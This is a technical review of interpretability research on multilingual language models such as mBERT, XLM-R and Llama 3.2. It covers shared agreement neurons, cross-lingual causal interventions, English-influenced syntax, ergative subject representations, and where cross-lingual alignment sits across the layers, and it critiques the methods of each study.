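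The observed overlaps were larger than expected by chance. Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 share 13 on average, and five random sets almost never have a neuron common to all five.

| Model | Construction | Layer | Shared by two languages, average | Shared by all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Simple | 8 | 24.9 | 3 |
| mBERT | Long coordination | 9 | 28.4 | 4 |
| XLM-R | Simple | 7 | 28.6 | 6 |
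| XLM-R | Long coordination | 7 | 43.4 | 10 |

Of 104 overlaps between two or more languages, 100 were statistically significant, and the other four all involved Hebrew. English and French shared 39 neurons for simple agreement in mBERT. De Varda and Marelli also ranked the neurons without a classifier, by how much each neuron's average value differed between right and wrong sentences. Most overlaps were again significant. But for simple agreement, this ranking gave mBERT more overlap than XLM-R, so XLM-R's advantage is less general than de Varda and Marelli claim.

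They interpret the higher overlap in long coordinations as a sign that complex sentences rely more on what the languages share. But in *The author knows many languages and likes to watch television*, the first verb already marks the number of the subject, so the classifier could succeed if the model merely compared *likes* with *knows*. The extra overlap may therefore come from this clue rather than from the distance.

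Single neurons were weak detectors. De Varda and Marelli picked the neurons with the highest average weights across languages and tested them on sentences with a prepositional phrase. The better of the two mBERT neurons identified 59% of the sentences correctly, and the better XLM-R neuron 64%. In Italian, which was not used to select the neurons, this XLM-R neuron also scored 64%, but the mBERT neuron scored 52%, no better than chance. Removing any of these neurons from the classifier's input made practically no difference, so many other neurons must carry the same information. De Varda and Marelli did not remove the neurons from the models themselves, so the experiment does not show how mBERT's predictions would change.

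### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in how the two studies calculated chance cannot explain their disagreement. Mueller, Xia and Linzen drew their neurons from all of mBERT. If agreement were concentrated in the same few layers in every language, the languages' neuron lists would overlap more than random lists even if the languages shared no mechanism. De Varda and Marelli avoided this problem by staying within one layer. Their test was therefore stricter, yet only they found significant overlap in mBERT.

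The length of the lists probably matters more. A list of 30 contains only the 0.3% of neurons with the largest effects, while a list of 100 contains 13% of a layer. The most influential neurons could differ between French and English even if the two languages shared some of a larger group of moderately influential neurons.

The studies also used different tasks, which may involve different neurons. Mueller, Xia and Linzen measured each neuron's effect on mBERT's prediction of a hidden verb. De Varda and Marelli let mBERT see the verb and looked for neurons whose activations correlated with an agreement mismatch.

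Large values could also have inflated the second result. Some dimensions of a BERT-type model vary far more than others regardless of the sentence, as Fosse and colleagues found in FlauBERT. These dimensions would have tended to rank high in every language when de Varda and Marelli compared average values, even if they had no special role in agreement. Repeating the ranking for an unrelated property would show how much overlap to expect from this effect alone.

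The two results can both be correct, because mBERT may represent agreement errors in partly the same neurons across languages while using mostly different neurons to predict the verb. The two studies can't confirm this because they used different sentences and different tasks. Applying both methods to the same French and English sentences would test it directly.

### Moving a direction from one language to another

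Both studies examined neurons one by one, but a model can also store grammatical number as a direction in its vectors, spread over many neurons. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) searched for such directions using distributed alignment search (DAS).

1. The researchers take two prompts that differ in the number of the subject, such as *The man near the cabinet ___* (the base) and *The men near the cabinet ___* (the source).
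2. They run both through the model and save the vectors b and s from the same layer and the same position in the sentence.
3. They measure how far each vector extends along a direction a, which is a vector of length 1. These two values are b·a and s·a.
4. They give the base vector the source's value along a and leave everything perpendicular to a unchanged. The new vector is b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a.
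5. They let the remaining layers run on b′ and check the probability of *are*, the correct verb for the source. Training adjusts a to raise this probability, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

If the vectors have only two numbers, with base b = (2, 5), source s = (−1, 7) and a = (1, 0), the new vector is (−1, 5). Its first number comes from the source and its second from the base. If this swap changes the prediction from *is* to *are*, the first number controls the verb.

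To test an English direction in another language, the researchers keep a and repeat steps 1 to 4 with vectors from that language, for example from the Italian *L'uomo vicino alla tavola ___* and *Gli uomini vicino alla tavola ___*. If the model's prediction switches from *è* to *sono*, both languages encode number at least partly along that direction. The structural probe also found directions that worked across languages, but it evaluates them by how well they reproduce a tree, whereas DAS uses the model's predictions.

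Boguraev and colleagues applied DAS to mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama 3.2, which have 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied 15 languages, 12 of them for number agreement. They also studied two other constructions, the choice between *he* and *she* after a name, and questions such as *I know what she saw*, in which *what* is the object of *saw*. The models were right at least 90% of the time in 115 of 128 combinations of model, language and construction, and fell below 80% only once.

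For every layer and position, Boguraev and colleagues trained a direction in one language and tested it on 100 new pairs in each of the others. The transfer score rises as the intervention makes the source's verb more probable and the base's verb less probable. They compared this score with those from two controls, one that replaced the verbs with unrelated words such as *dog* and *give* and one that applied the direction to a different construction. Transfer between languages was significantly higher than both controls for all three constructions in all four models.

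A direction might also transfer because it links *is* to its translations, without representing number in general. Boguraev and colleagues therefore took the directions trained on *is* and *are* and tested them on *has* and *have* and the equivalent verbs in the other languages. Transfer remained significantly above both controls for number agreement, which makes a purely word-based explanation unlikely.

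Transfer varied between languages. For number agreement, directions worked significantly better within a language family than across all languages at the preposition (*near*), but at the nouns this was true only in some models. Grammatical similarity predicted transfer more consistently. Boguraev and colleagues measured the distance between languages using a database of syntactic features. An increase of one standard deviation in this distance lowered the transfer score for number agreement by 0.43 to 0.58, depending on the position. The effect of distance was significant for every construction and position. Model size had no significant effect of its own.

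It is hard to tell what causes this effect, because grammatically similar languages also tend to share more tokens and related words, and Boguraev and colleagues lacked the data to separate these factors. Transfer exceeded the controls even between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation. In mGPT, the amount of training text in a language was only weakly correlated (0.18) with how well its number direction transferred. Directions tended to transfer better both to and from languages that were similar to many of the others, but these correlations are based on at most 13 languages.

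All four models generate text from left to right, unlike BERT-type models. Mueller, Xia and Linzen had already found neurons common to several languages in XGLM, which also generates text this way. The results therefore extend the XGLM finding to newer models but do not settle the question for mBERT. Two languages could use directions that only partly overlap. An English direction would then work to some extent in French even though the 30 most influential neurons were mostly different. Chi and colleagues used probes and found this kind of partial overlap in mBERT's syntactic subspaces. Training a DAS direction on masked English verbs in mBERT and applying it to French ones would show whether mBERT's predictions depend on that overlap.

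## English influence on mBERT's Spanish and Greek

A Spanish speaker can say "she lives in Peru" as either *Ella habita en Perú* or *Habita en Perú*. Spanish speakers often leave out the subject pronoun because the verb ending usually shows the subject's person and number, whereas English requires the pronoun. If English has affected mBERT's Spanish, mBERT might favour the version with *ella* more than a monolingual Spanish model does. An agreement test would not detect this, because such tests have one right answer and both versions are correct.

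In *Multilingual BERT has an accent*, Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky (2022) looked for English influence on mBERT's handling of Spanish subject pronouns and Greek word order. In Greek, the subject can come before the verb, as in English, for example in *ο ποταμός κυλά* ("the river flows"). It can also come after the verb, as in a treebank sentence that translates word for word as "the score of the game opened Wayne Rooney", meaning that Rooney opened the scoring. Greek speakers choose the order depending on what they want to emphasise.

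### Comparing two correct constructions

Papadimitriou and colleagues used unaltered sentences from UD treebanks, because deleting a pronoun from a sentence can make it awkward. In Spanish, they kept sentences whose root is a verb, except those with *haber* in the sense of "there is", which cannot take a stated subject, and those with the impersonal *se*. This left 283 sentences with a subject pronoun and 2,656 with no stated subject. From the Greek treebank, they took 1,446 sentences with the subject first and 425 with the verb first. In both languages, the sentences in one set have no counterparts with the same meaning in the other.

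BERT-type models have no standard way to assign a probability to a whole sentence. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore scored one word in each. In Spanish this was the main verb, and in Greek it was the subject or the verb, whichever came first. For each model they computed

r = average score in the English-like sentences / average score in the other sentences

Suppose a Spanish model gives the verb an average score of 0.6 in both sets, so that r is 1. If mBERT's averages are 0.45 with a pronoun and 0.3 without one, its r is 1.5. The ratio r depends only on the imbalance between the two sets, so mBERT's lower overall scores do not affect it.

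An earlier student project, Lopez's *Does Multilingual BERT Have an English Accent?*, shows why the second set is necessary. It found that the Spanish model BETO gave words in sentences without pronouns far higher probabilities than mBERT did. But the project had no sentences with pronouns for comparison, so the result could have meant only that BETO was better at Spanish.

The published study compared mBERT with BETO in Spanish and with GreekBERT in Greek. mBERT's ratio was significantly higher in both languages (p < 0.05). Papadimitriou and colleagues plotted the ratios as bars but did not state their values, so the study establishes the direction of the difference more clearly than its size. The Spanish result shows that mBERT favours stated pronouns more than BETO does, but not that it favours them outright.

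### Does the difference come from English?

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe the scores as logits, the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. If they divided raw logits, two models that assign identical probabilities could have different ratios. For example, adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but turns a ratio of 6 to 4 (1.5) into one of 16 to 14 (about 1.14).

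Even if the scores are reliable, a poor grasp of Spanish could produce the same result as English influence. In *yo volveré* ("I will return"), the pronoun *yo* indicates that the verb has a first-person singular ending. Sentences without the pronoun are harder because they have one less clue, and a model with a poorer grasp of Spanish may lose more on them. Rönnqvist, Kanerva and colleagues (2019) found in *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?* that mBERT was clearly worse than single-language models at filling gaps and generating text in several languages.

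The Greek test avoids this clue but has another weakness. The scored word is a noun when the subject comes first and a verb when the verb comes first. Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that this cannot bias the comparison, because both models are scored on the same mixture. That holds only if mBERT is at no greater disadvantage on Greek verbs than on nouns. If its vocabulary or training text suits nouns better, its ratio will rise even if it has no word-order preference.

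The accent could also come directly from the training text. All of mBERT's Spanish and Greek text came from Wikipedia, and Papadimitriou and colleagues note that Wikipedia articles are often translations, frequently from English. Translators may carry over English pronoun use and word order. If so, a Spanish-only model trained on the same articles would acquire the same accent, and mBERT's shared layers would not be the cause. As in the other comparisons between mBERT and single-language models, the models also differ in their tokenizers and in the genre and amount of their training text.

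Other languages share the features described as "English-like". French and German also normally require subject pronouns, and many of mBERT's 104 languages put the subject before the verb. English is the most plausible source because it had the largest share of the training text, but the experiment cannot separate its influence from that of the other languages. Papadimitriou and colleagues name both an English-biased representation space and poorer data as possible causes, and call for controlled experiments.

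Such an experiment would train one model on Spanish alone, one on Spanish and English, and one on Spanish and Italian, which drops pronouns as Spanish does. All three would use the same tokenizer and the same Spanish text, none of it translated. If the preference for stated pronouns rose only in the model trained with English, English would be the likely cause. Training each model several times would show how much the preference varies by chance.

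In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in the opposite direction. They trained small GPT-2 models, each on English and one of 15 other languages, including Spanish and Greek, and measured how the other language affected the model's English. They sampled a billion tokens per language, built a balanced tokenizer for each pair, and trained an English-only baseline with the same tokenizer. They introduced English either at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps.

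They then counted the minimal pairs that the baseline got right and the bilingual model got wrong. When English was present from the start, the number of these errors correlated only weakly and non-significantly with how much the other language's syntax differs from English (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.37). When English arrived last, the correlation was 0.74, with more distant languages causing more errors. Influence was also weaker on whichever language was dominant, so a model that has learned mostly English might carry English patterns into Spanish more than the reverse. But the test used grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, so it does not show what happens when both options are grammatical, as with including or omitting a Spanish subject pronoun.

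*On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that asymmetries between languages persisted when the order of training was reversed, which suggests that features of the target language may be responsible. Changing the training order is therefore not enough to identify the source of an effect.

### Subjects in ergative languages

If a majority pattern can spread through mBERT, English is not the only possible source. Most of the languages for which researchers have large treebanks treat a subject the same way whether or not the verb has an object. English uses *she* in both *she laughed* and *she chased him*, and this system is called nominative–accusative. An ergative language instead gives the subject of a verb without an object the same form as an object. Basque is an example:

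| Basque | Meaning | Form of "the man" |
|---|---|---|
| *Gizonak txakurra ikusi du* | The man has seen the dog | *gizonak* (ergative) |
| *Gizona etorri da* | The man has come | *gizona* (absolutive, like *txakurra*, "the dog") |

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) tested whether mBERT's vectors reflect this difference. For each of 24 languages, they took 1,012 subject nouns and 1,012 object nouns from UD sentences that contain both, and trained a small neural classifier on each layer to tell them apart. They then tested the classifiers on intransitive subjects, like *the man* in *the man has come*, which had not appeared in training. The classifiers could only label these as subjects or objects, so the label shows which of the two their vectors resemble more.

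The classifiers separated ordinary subjects from objects best in layers 7 to 10, with over 90% accuracy in most languages. They labelled most intransitive subjects as subjects, but less consistently than transitive ones. This gap was largest in Basque and in Hindi and Urdu, which use ergative marking only in some sentences.

Within Basque, a classifier could get this result by detecting the ending *-k*, which *gizonak* has and *gizona* lacks. The tests across languages are more informative because the other languages lack that ending. Classifiers trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu were also more likely to label intransitive subjects in other languages as objects. A regression estimated a statistically significant difference in probability of 0.11. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that mBERT encodes a language's case system even in the vectors of transitive nouns, where the two systems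 make the same distinction.

This conclusion is based on only three languages, two of which, Hindi and Urdu, are closely related. All three normally put the verb last, so word order could contribute to the difference. Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, also had relatively low scores for intransitive subjects.

No classifier adopted a fully ergative system. Papadimitriou and colleagues take this as a sign that the many nominative languages have biased mBERT's vector space. But their labelling may be partly responsible. They counted a subject as intransitive if the sentence stated no object, and Basque speakers can omit objects. In *Gizonak ikusi du* ("the man has seen it"), *gizonak* is ergative, but this rule would label it an intransitive subject. Such examples would make Basque look less ergative than it is.

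The distinction between subjects and objects generally transferred well between languages. At layer 10, classifiers trained on one language and tested on another averaged 82.61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. English did not stand out as a training or test language. If the other languages followed a pattern set by English, one might expect the English classifier to transfer best, so this result is some evidence against English being dominant, at least in how mBERT separates subjects from objects.

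In the passive sentence *the lawyer was chased by a cat*, *lawyer* is the grammatical subject but does not do the chasing. The classifiers gave mixed results for such nouns, even in the layers where they reliably identified other subjects. Animate nouns (those for people and animals) also had a 16% higher probability of being labelled as subjects than inanimate nouns with the same grammatical role.

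Papadimitriou and colleagues infer that mBERT represents subjecthood as a matter of degree that depends partly on meaning, as some linguists have proposed for human language. But transitive subjects are more often animate than objects are, so using animacy helped the classifiers fit their training examples. Even if mBERT encoded grammatical role and animacy separately, the classifiers would still combine them. Training on equal numbers of animate subjects and animate objects would remove the correlation between animacy and role.

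### English bias in newer models

Whether newer models omit pronouns as native speakers do is still an open question, at least in Chinese. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) examines how well models interpret omitted pronouns but leaves that question for future work.

*Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) tested language models on ambiguous sentences such as *I met the sister of the singer who lives in Madrid*, where either the sister or the singer could live in Madrid. Earlier research found that English and Chinese speakers tend to choose the nearer noun, *singer*, while Spanish, Russian, Japanese and Korean speakers tend to choose *sister*. The models mostly followed the English pattern in all six languages, though Llama 3.1 slightly preferred the other reading in Russian. English training text could explain this,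 but so could a general tendency to attach clauses to the nearest noun.

In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) had six models describe 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, French and Chinese, then compared the dependency trees of the output with those of human-written articles. Every model's syntax differed clearly from human syntax, even in English, so the difference alone doesn't prove an English accent.

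In a two-dimensional plot, the structures in Llama 3.1's Chinese lay closer to human English than to human Chinese. Sequences of a pronoun, an auxiliary and a verb, typical of English passives like *he was named*, occurred 175 times per 40,000 sequences in human English, 56 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese and 10 times in human Chinese. Guo and colleagues chose this pattern as an illustration, so it does not show how common such cases are.

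The strongest test is CALQUE, a benchmark of 5,583 sentence pairs in seven languages that Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *I play of the cello*. For example, French speakers say *Je joue du violoncelle*, literally "I play of the cello", while a literal translation from English gives the unnatural *Je joue le violoncelle*. Each contrast also has an English pair, here *I play the cello* and *I play of the cello*. Native speakers rated the sentences, and the main benchmark keeps only pairs in which they preferred the native wording.

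Sentences in a pair can differ in length and in how common their words are. Nakai and colleagues therefore scored each sentence S with

SLOR(S) = [log p(S) − log p_uni(S)] / |S|

where p(S) is the model's probability for the sentence, p_uni(S) is the product of its tokens' individual frequencies, and |S| is its length. If the native version has six tokens, a log probability of −24 and a frequency term of −54, its score is 5. A five-token translation with −23 and −45 scores 4.4. The translation is more probable as a whole, but the native version wins once length and word frequency are taken into account.

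Of the 39 models, the 28 trained mainly on English scored native wording higher much more consistently in English than in the other languages. In German, Swedish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese, they often scored the English-derived version higher. Model size had little association with the results. Models with more training in a particular non-English language did better in that language than in other non-English languages.

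Lower scores outside English could again reflect general weakness in those languages, so Nakai and colleagues added a control that the Spanish and Greek study lacked. They tested only Japanese, comparing native wording with literal translations from English and from the five other languages. For the same meaning, models rejected wording derived from English less strongly than wording derived from the other languages (p < 0.001), a difference that weak Japanese alone would not predict.

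The selection of constructions may have enlarged the measured bias. Nakai and colleagues took candidate constructions from the writing of language learners whose first language was English, and prioritised those on which one multilingual model often failed to prefer the native correction. This favours constructions where models are especially likely to prefer English-derived wording. They also do not separate English influence inside the model from the effect of translated text in the training data. Japanese websites presumably contain more text translated from English than from Swedish, so a model trained only on Japanese might show some of the same bias.

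## Language identity and shared content inside mBERT

To fill the gap in the French sentence *Les chiens ___* ("the dogs ___"), mBERT has to predict a French verb that suits dogs, such as *aboient* rather than *bark*. Its vectors must therefore encode both the content of a sentence and its language. If content varies along some directions of the 768-dimensional space and language along others, a classifier can use the content and ignore the language.

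Pires and colleagues looked for shared content mainly through zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. They fine-tuned mBERT on a task in one language and tested it in another, with no labelled examples in that language.

### Transfer across scripts and word orders

Shared tokens can produce some transfer on their own, especially for names such as *Berlin* that are spelled alike in several languages. Pires and colleagues therefore measured how much the subword tokens of entities overlapped between each pair of 16 languages. With English BERT, the F1 score depended directly on this overlap and was close to zero when the scripts differed. With mBERT, overlap made little difference across a wide range, and pairs with almost none still scored 40% to 70%. English BERT reached 84% in Dutch after fine-tuning on Dutch, so a lack of suitable tokens does not explain its poor transfer.

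mBERT transferred part-of-speech tagging well between Urdu and Hindi, which are closely related but use different scripts. After fine-tuning on Urdu alone, it tagged 91.1% of Hindi words correctly, compared with 97.1% after fine-tuning on Hindi. After fine-tuning on English, it tagged 87.1% of Bulgarian words correctly but only 49.4% of Japanese words. Pires and colleagues suspected that word order explained the gap, since English and Bulgarian put the verb between subject and object and Japanese puts it last. They averaged the tagging scores by word order, excluding cases where the training and test languages were the same.

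| Fine-tuned on | Tested on subject–verb–object languages | Tested on verb-final languages |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object languages | 81.6 | 66.5 |
| Verb-final languages | 64.0 | 64.2 |

They concluded that mBERT can apply a learned structure to new vocabulary but does not learn to rearrange it for a different word order. The table supports this only for the subject–verb–object languages. Results on the verb-final languages were slightly better after training on subject–verb–object languages than after training on other verb-final ones. Most of the subject–verb–object languages are European and many are closely related, whereas the verb-final group includes Basque, Japanese, Tamil and Turkish, which are unrelated. Relatedness could therefore explain much of the 81.6 for transfer among subject–verb–object languages.

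Transfer also depends on how a language was written in the pretraining text. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on ordinary Hindi and English and tested it on sentences that mix the two. It tagged 86.6% of the words correctly when the Hindi words were in their usual script, but only 50.4% when they were in Latin letters, a spelling its pretraining had not prepared it for.

Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested transfer from English more broadly, with 39 languages and five tasks (document classification, natural language inference, named entities, tagging and parsing). In tagging, mBERT averaged 84.3% in the other languages, compared with 97.4% when they fine-tuned it on each language itself. The drop was larger in parsing. The labelled attachment score was 72.7 in French and 15.7 in Japanese, compared with 85.4 and 87.4 after training on those languages. mBERT still did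 better in four of the five tasks than earlier methods based on bilingual word vectors, without the bilingual dictionaries that some of those methods used.

### Translating a sentence by adding a vector

Fine-tuning changes the network, so good transfer does not show how languages were arranged in mBERT beforehand. Pires and colleagues tested the model without fine-tuning. For 5,000 English sentences and their German translations, they averaged each sentence's token vectors at each layer. They then computed the average vector difference between a German sentence and its English counterpart, added it to each English vector, and checked whether the nearest German vector belonged to the right translation.

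An invented example with three sentences and two-number vectors shows how this works.

| Sentence | English vector | German vector | German minus English | English plus mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| B | (2, 0) | (7, 2) | (5, 2) | (7, 1) |
| C | (1, 3) | (6, 3) | (5, 0) | (6, 4) |

The mean difference is (5, 1). Before the shift, German sentence A is the nearest German vector to all three English sentences, so the accuracy is one in three. After the shift, English A lands exactly on its translation. B and C each land one unit from theirs and at least two units from the other German sentences, so all three matches are correct. In this example, the two languages are far apart, but their sentences are arranged similarly.

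mBERT's real vectors behaved much like this. The English–German accuracy was above 50% in all but the bottom layers, where picking at random among 5,000 sentences would almost never succeed. English–Russian and Urdu–Hindi gave similar curves. Names and numbers that look the same in both languages could help the matching, but they are already present at the bottom of the network, where accuracy was low. Accuracy fell again in the last few layers. Pires and colleagues suggest that mBERT needs more language-specific information there to predict the missing word.

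The shift contains very little information. The mean of the differences equals the difference between the two means, here (6, 2) for German minus (1, 1) for English, so computing it does not require knowing which sentences are translations of each other. One average sentence vector per language accounts for enough of the distance between two languages to make it possible to find translations.

### Language identity in every layer

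mBERT retains information about a text's language even as it builds up content shared across languages. Wu and Dredze froze mBERT, averaged its vectors for the first two sentences of each of a set of short Wikipedia texts in 99 languages, and trained a linear classifier to name the language. The classifier was right about 96% of the time in every layer they tested, with no clear difference between layers.

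A classifier's success at identifying the language from mBERT's layers shows that this information stays available, but not how much of the representation space it takes up. Scripts and common words already identify most languages, so a classifier could score well from the input alone, and such a strong signal can easily survive what each layer adds. The classifier needs only a few directions in the vector, and the rest can still be much the same for a sentence and its translation.

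### Removing or swapping the language means

If each language has its own average vector, subtracting it should leave something closer to pure content. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser proposed this in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020), centring each language's vectors on zero. In *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (2020), Liu, Hsu and colleagues say the method has improved translation retrieval, but their own experiments were less favourable to it.

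Liu and colleagues compared centring with Pires and colleagues' swapping method, which subtracts one language's mean vector and adds the other's. They matched sentences by the cosine similarity of their layer 8 vectors. On a collection covering 11 languages besides English, centring lowered accuracy in ten and left Thai unchanged, while swapping raised it in eight. In French, for instance, accuracy was 64.3% with the original vectors, 63.7% after centring and 67.0% after swapping. In Vietnamese, both methods lowered accuracy by about ten points.

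The two methods are equivalent under ordinary distance, because moving both languages to a common centre leaves the same gaps as moving one onto the other. They differ under cosine similarity because it depends on the angle measured from the zero point, and centring moves the zero point into the middle of the sentences. In the example above, English B misses its translation by one unit under either method, but the angle is about 8° after the swap and 45° after centring. Liu and colleagues argue along these lines that centring is more sensitive to errors in the estimated means. However, centring also widens the angles between unrelated sentences, so it will not necessarily do worse, and the results may depend on the layer and the texts.

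Swapping language means is also a causal test. Liu and colleagues fed English sentences into mBERT, replaced the English mean with another language's at layer 10, and let the remaining layers predict words. With a weak shift, the French version of one sentence began "girl qui can help me est all la way across town". The Chinese version had the Chinese words for "me" and "city" in place of *me* and *town*. Stronger shifts converted more words but eventually produced mostly commas and fragments, and the translations were much worse than those from dedicated methods. Shifting in the opposite direction kept the output in English. The language mean therefore influences which language mBERT predicts. Wu and Dredze could not establish this from their classifier's 96% accuracy.

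### Resetting layers before fine-tuning

To find where mBERT aligns different languages, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, replaced the pretrained weights of two neighbouring layers with random ones, fine-tuned the whole network on English, and tested it in English and 16 other languages. If a pair of layers matters for the task in general, resetting it should lower performance in English too, but if it matters for transfer, performance should drop more in the other languages.

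The first row of the table shows the intact model's scores, and the other rows show the change after a reset. Parsing scores are labelled attachment scores, tagging scores are accuracies, and entity scores are F1. Each figure for "others" is an average over the 16 languages.

| Layers reset | Parsing, English | Parsing, others | Tagging, English | Tagging, others | Entities, English | Entities, others |
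|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 53.2 | 96.5 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 64.2 |
| 1–2 | −1.0 | −15.8 | −0.3 | −8.9 | −2.7 | −8.3 |
| 3–4 | −0.7 | −6.5 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| 5–6 | −0.9 | −3.4 | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| 7–8 | −0.6 | −1.5 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 9–10 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 11–12 | −0.1 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Resetting the lowest layers harms cross-lingual transfer most, and the harm shrinks steadily with depth. Results were similar with Russian or Arabic as the training language. Resetting more layers at once makes the contrast between English and French clearer. With layers 1 to 4 reset, the parsing score fell from 88.6 to 83.1 in English but from 68.9 to 37.3 in French. With all 12 layers reset, English still scored 74.6, while French dropped to 3.7. Resetting layers 9 to 12 did not lower the French score.

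Muller and colleagues conclude that mBERT consists of a multilingual encoder in the lower layers, which aligns the languages, and a predictor in the upper layers, which does the task regardless of language. Wu and Dredze's results fit the claim about the lower layers. They found that transfer generally improved when they froze the lowest layers during fine-tuning on English, up to layer 3 for tasks about words and layer 6 for tasks about whole texts. If these layers hold the alignment, keeping fine-tuning from changing them should help.

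Muller and colleagues tested whether resetting mBERT's lower layers hurts parsing on any unfamiliar text, whatever the language. They fine-tuned on a mixture of English legal texts, news and Wikipedia, then tested the parser on other kinds of English. Resetting the first two layers lowered the parser's score by 0.9 points on literature, 2.1 on web text and 2.0 on tweets. The score fell by 5.8 points on French translations of the original English test sentences, which differed from the originals only in language. This is a strong control, though the French set has only 110 sentences.

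The effect varies more in size than in direction. Resetting the same two layers lowered the French score by 21.3 points in the main parsing experiment, 13.6 in a second set of results, and 5.8 or 7.9 in the comparison of text types. Differences in the training and test sets must explain part of this variation. The figures are not a reliable measure of how much of mBERT's alignment each layer provides.

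Another possible reason for the drop in French is that fine-tuning on English can repair the damaged layers for English words but gives the network few chances to repair them for French ones. The lower layers might therefore matter because they contain separate knowledge of each language, not because they align languages. The Russian and Arabic results count against this to some extent. With the first two layers reset, a Russian parser lost only 0.8 points when the fine-tuning was also in Russian, and the Arabic parser lost equally little. Fine-tuning on a treebank in one language can largely replace what these layers encode about that language, but it cannot restore the relation between that language and another.

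Muller and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing the vectors for 1,000 translated sentences using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same items. The similarity between English and Russian rose to about 78% at layer 5 and then declined, and the pattern was much the same before and after fine-tuning. Resetting the lower layers reduced the similarity. Languages more similar to English on this measure also lost less performance in transfer, with rank correlations of 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for tagging and 0.47 for entity recognition. Like the correlations that Xu and colleagues found for syntactic difference, these do not show that alignment causes better transfer.

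The claim about the upper layers is weaker. Fine-tuning can replace the pretrained weights in layers 9 to 12, so these three tasks do not depend on them, but this does not show that the intact layers are insensitive to language. The similarity between English and Russian falls in the upper half of the model. Those layers were trained to predict words in a particular language, which has little value for a parser or tagger, and discarding that training may even help slightly.

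### Language identity after fine-tuning

In *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021) tested how fine-tuning affects language identity in the final layer. They fine-tuned mBERT on English, either for tagging or for natural language inference, then froze it and trained a linear classifier to recognise 33 languages. The classifier predicted the language of each token for tagging and of each whole text for inference. The scores are F1 values averaged over languages, in percent.

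| Fine-tuning task | Test texts | Language identification before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Treebanks | 78.3 | 0.3 |
| Tagging | Wikipedia | 59.3 | 0.5 |
| Inference | Inference sentences | 49.8 | 39.2 |
| Inference | Wikipedia | 97.0 | 97.2 |

Tanti and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning devotes mBERT's limited capacity to the task at the expense of telling languages apart, and more so for tagging than for inference. Plots of the final vectors support the general idea. Before fine-tuning, the vectors from the task data grouped fairly clearly by language, and afterwards the languages were mixed and the vectors grouped by label.

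The near-total collapse after tagging is harder to believe. A score of 0.3 is about what a classifier would get by giving the same answer every time. Tanti and colleagues chose the training settings that best suited the task and reused them for the language classifier. For the fine-tuned tagger, this meant a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times higher than for the classifier on the original model. The language classifier may therefore have failed to learn from information that was still present. Tanti and colleagues also trained mBERT with a learning rate ten times higher for tagging than for natural language inference, which could account for some of the difference between the tasks.

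After inference training, the classifier recognised the language of Wikipedia text almost perfectly, yet the vectors hardly grouped by language either before or after that training. Edmiston had found the same contrast for inflection.

Tanti and colleagues tested whether transfer improves when fine-tuning deliberately removes language identity. They tried two methods, both of which adjust mBERT to make the language classifier fail while mBERT learns the task. Tagging scores fell from 59.6 to 53.5 with one method and 56.8 with the other, and inference scores fell from 66.3 to about 62 with both. They infer that forced unlearning interferes with a balance that ordinary fine-tuning already reaches. But with the best settings for these runs, mBERT learned 10 to 100 times more slowly than in ordinary fine-tuning, so the models may just have learned less of the task. The experiment doesn't support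 the idea that language identity holds transfer back, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

### 58 languages, brain recordings and larger models

Later work has found the same rise and fall across mBERT's layers with different material. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used the text of *The Little Prince* in English, French and Chinese, about 1,650 sentences in each. The correlation between mBERT's vectors for corresponding sentences rose up to layer 8 and then gradually fell. Muller and colleagues had found the peak at layer 5 using CKA. The peak layer seems to depend on the measure, since CKA compares the arrangement of a whole set of sentences, while a correlation compares two vectors number by number.

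Zada and colleagues also translated the English text into 55 more languages and compared mBERT's middle-layer vectors for all 58. The languages grouped largely by family, with Germanic, Romance and Balto-Slavic clusters, and Mandarin lay closest to Japanese and Vietnamese. The vectors therefore differ systematically by language even at this layer, where translations are most alike. Because every translation was made from English, some languages may look more alike than they would in original texts.

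Zada and colleagues used brain recordings from people who had listened to the story in their native language. For each listener, they fitted a model that predicts activity in small regions of the brain from mBERT's vectors for the text in that language, then replaced those vectors with the ones for another language. The closer the new language was to the native one in mBERT's space, the better the predictions, with correlations of 0.87 for English listeners and 0.79 for French ones. Much of this follows from the method, because a fitted model makes similar predictions from similar inputs. The results show that what mBERT shares between languages includes information related to brain activity during listening, but not that brains group languages by family as mBERT does.

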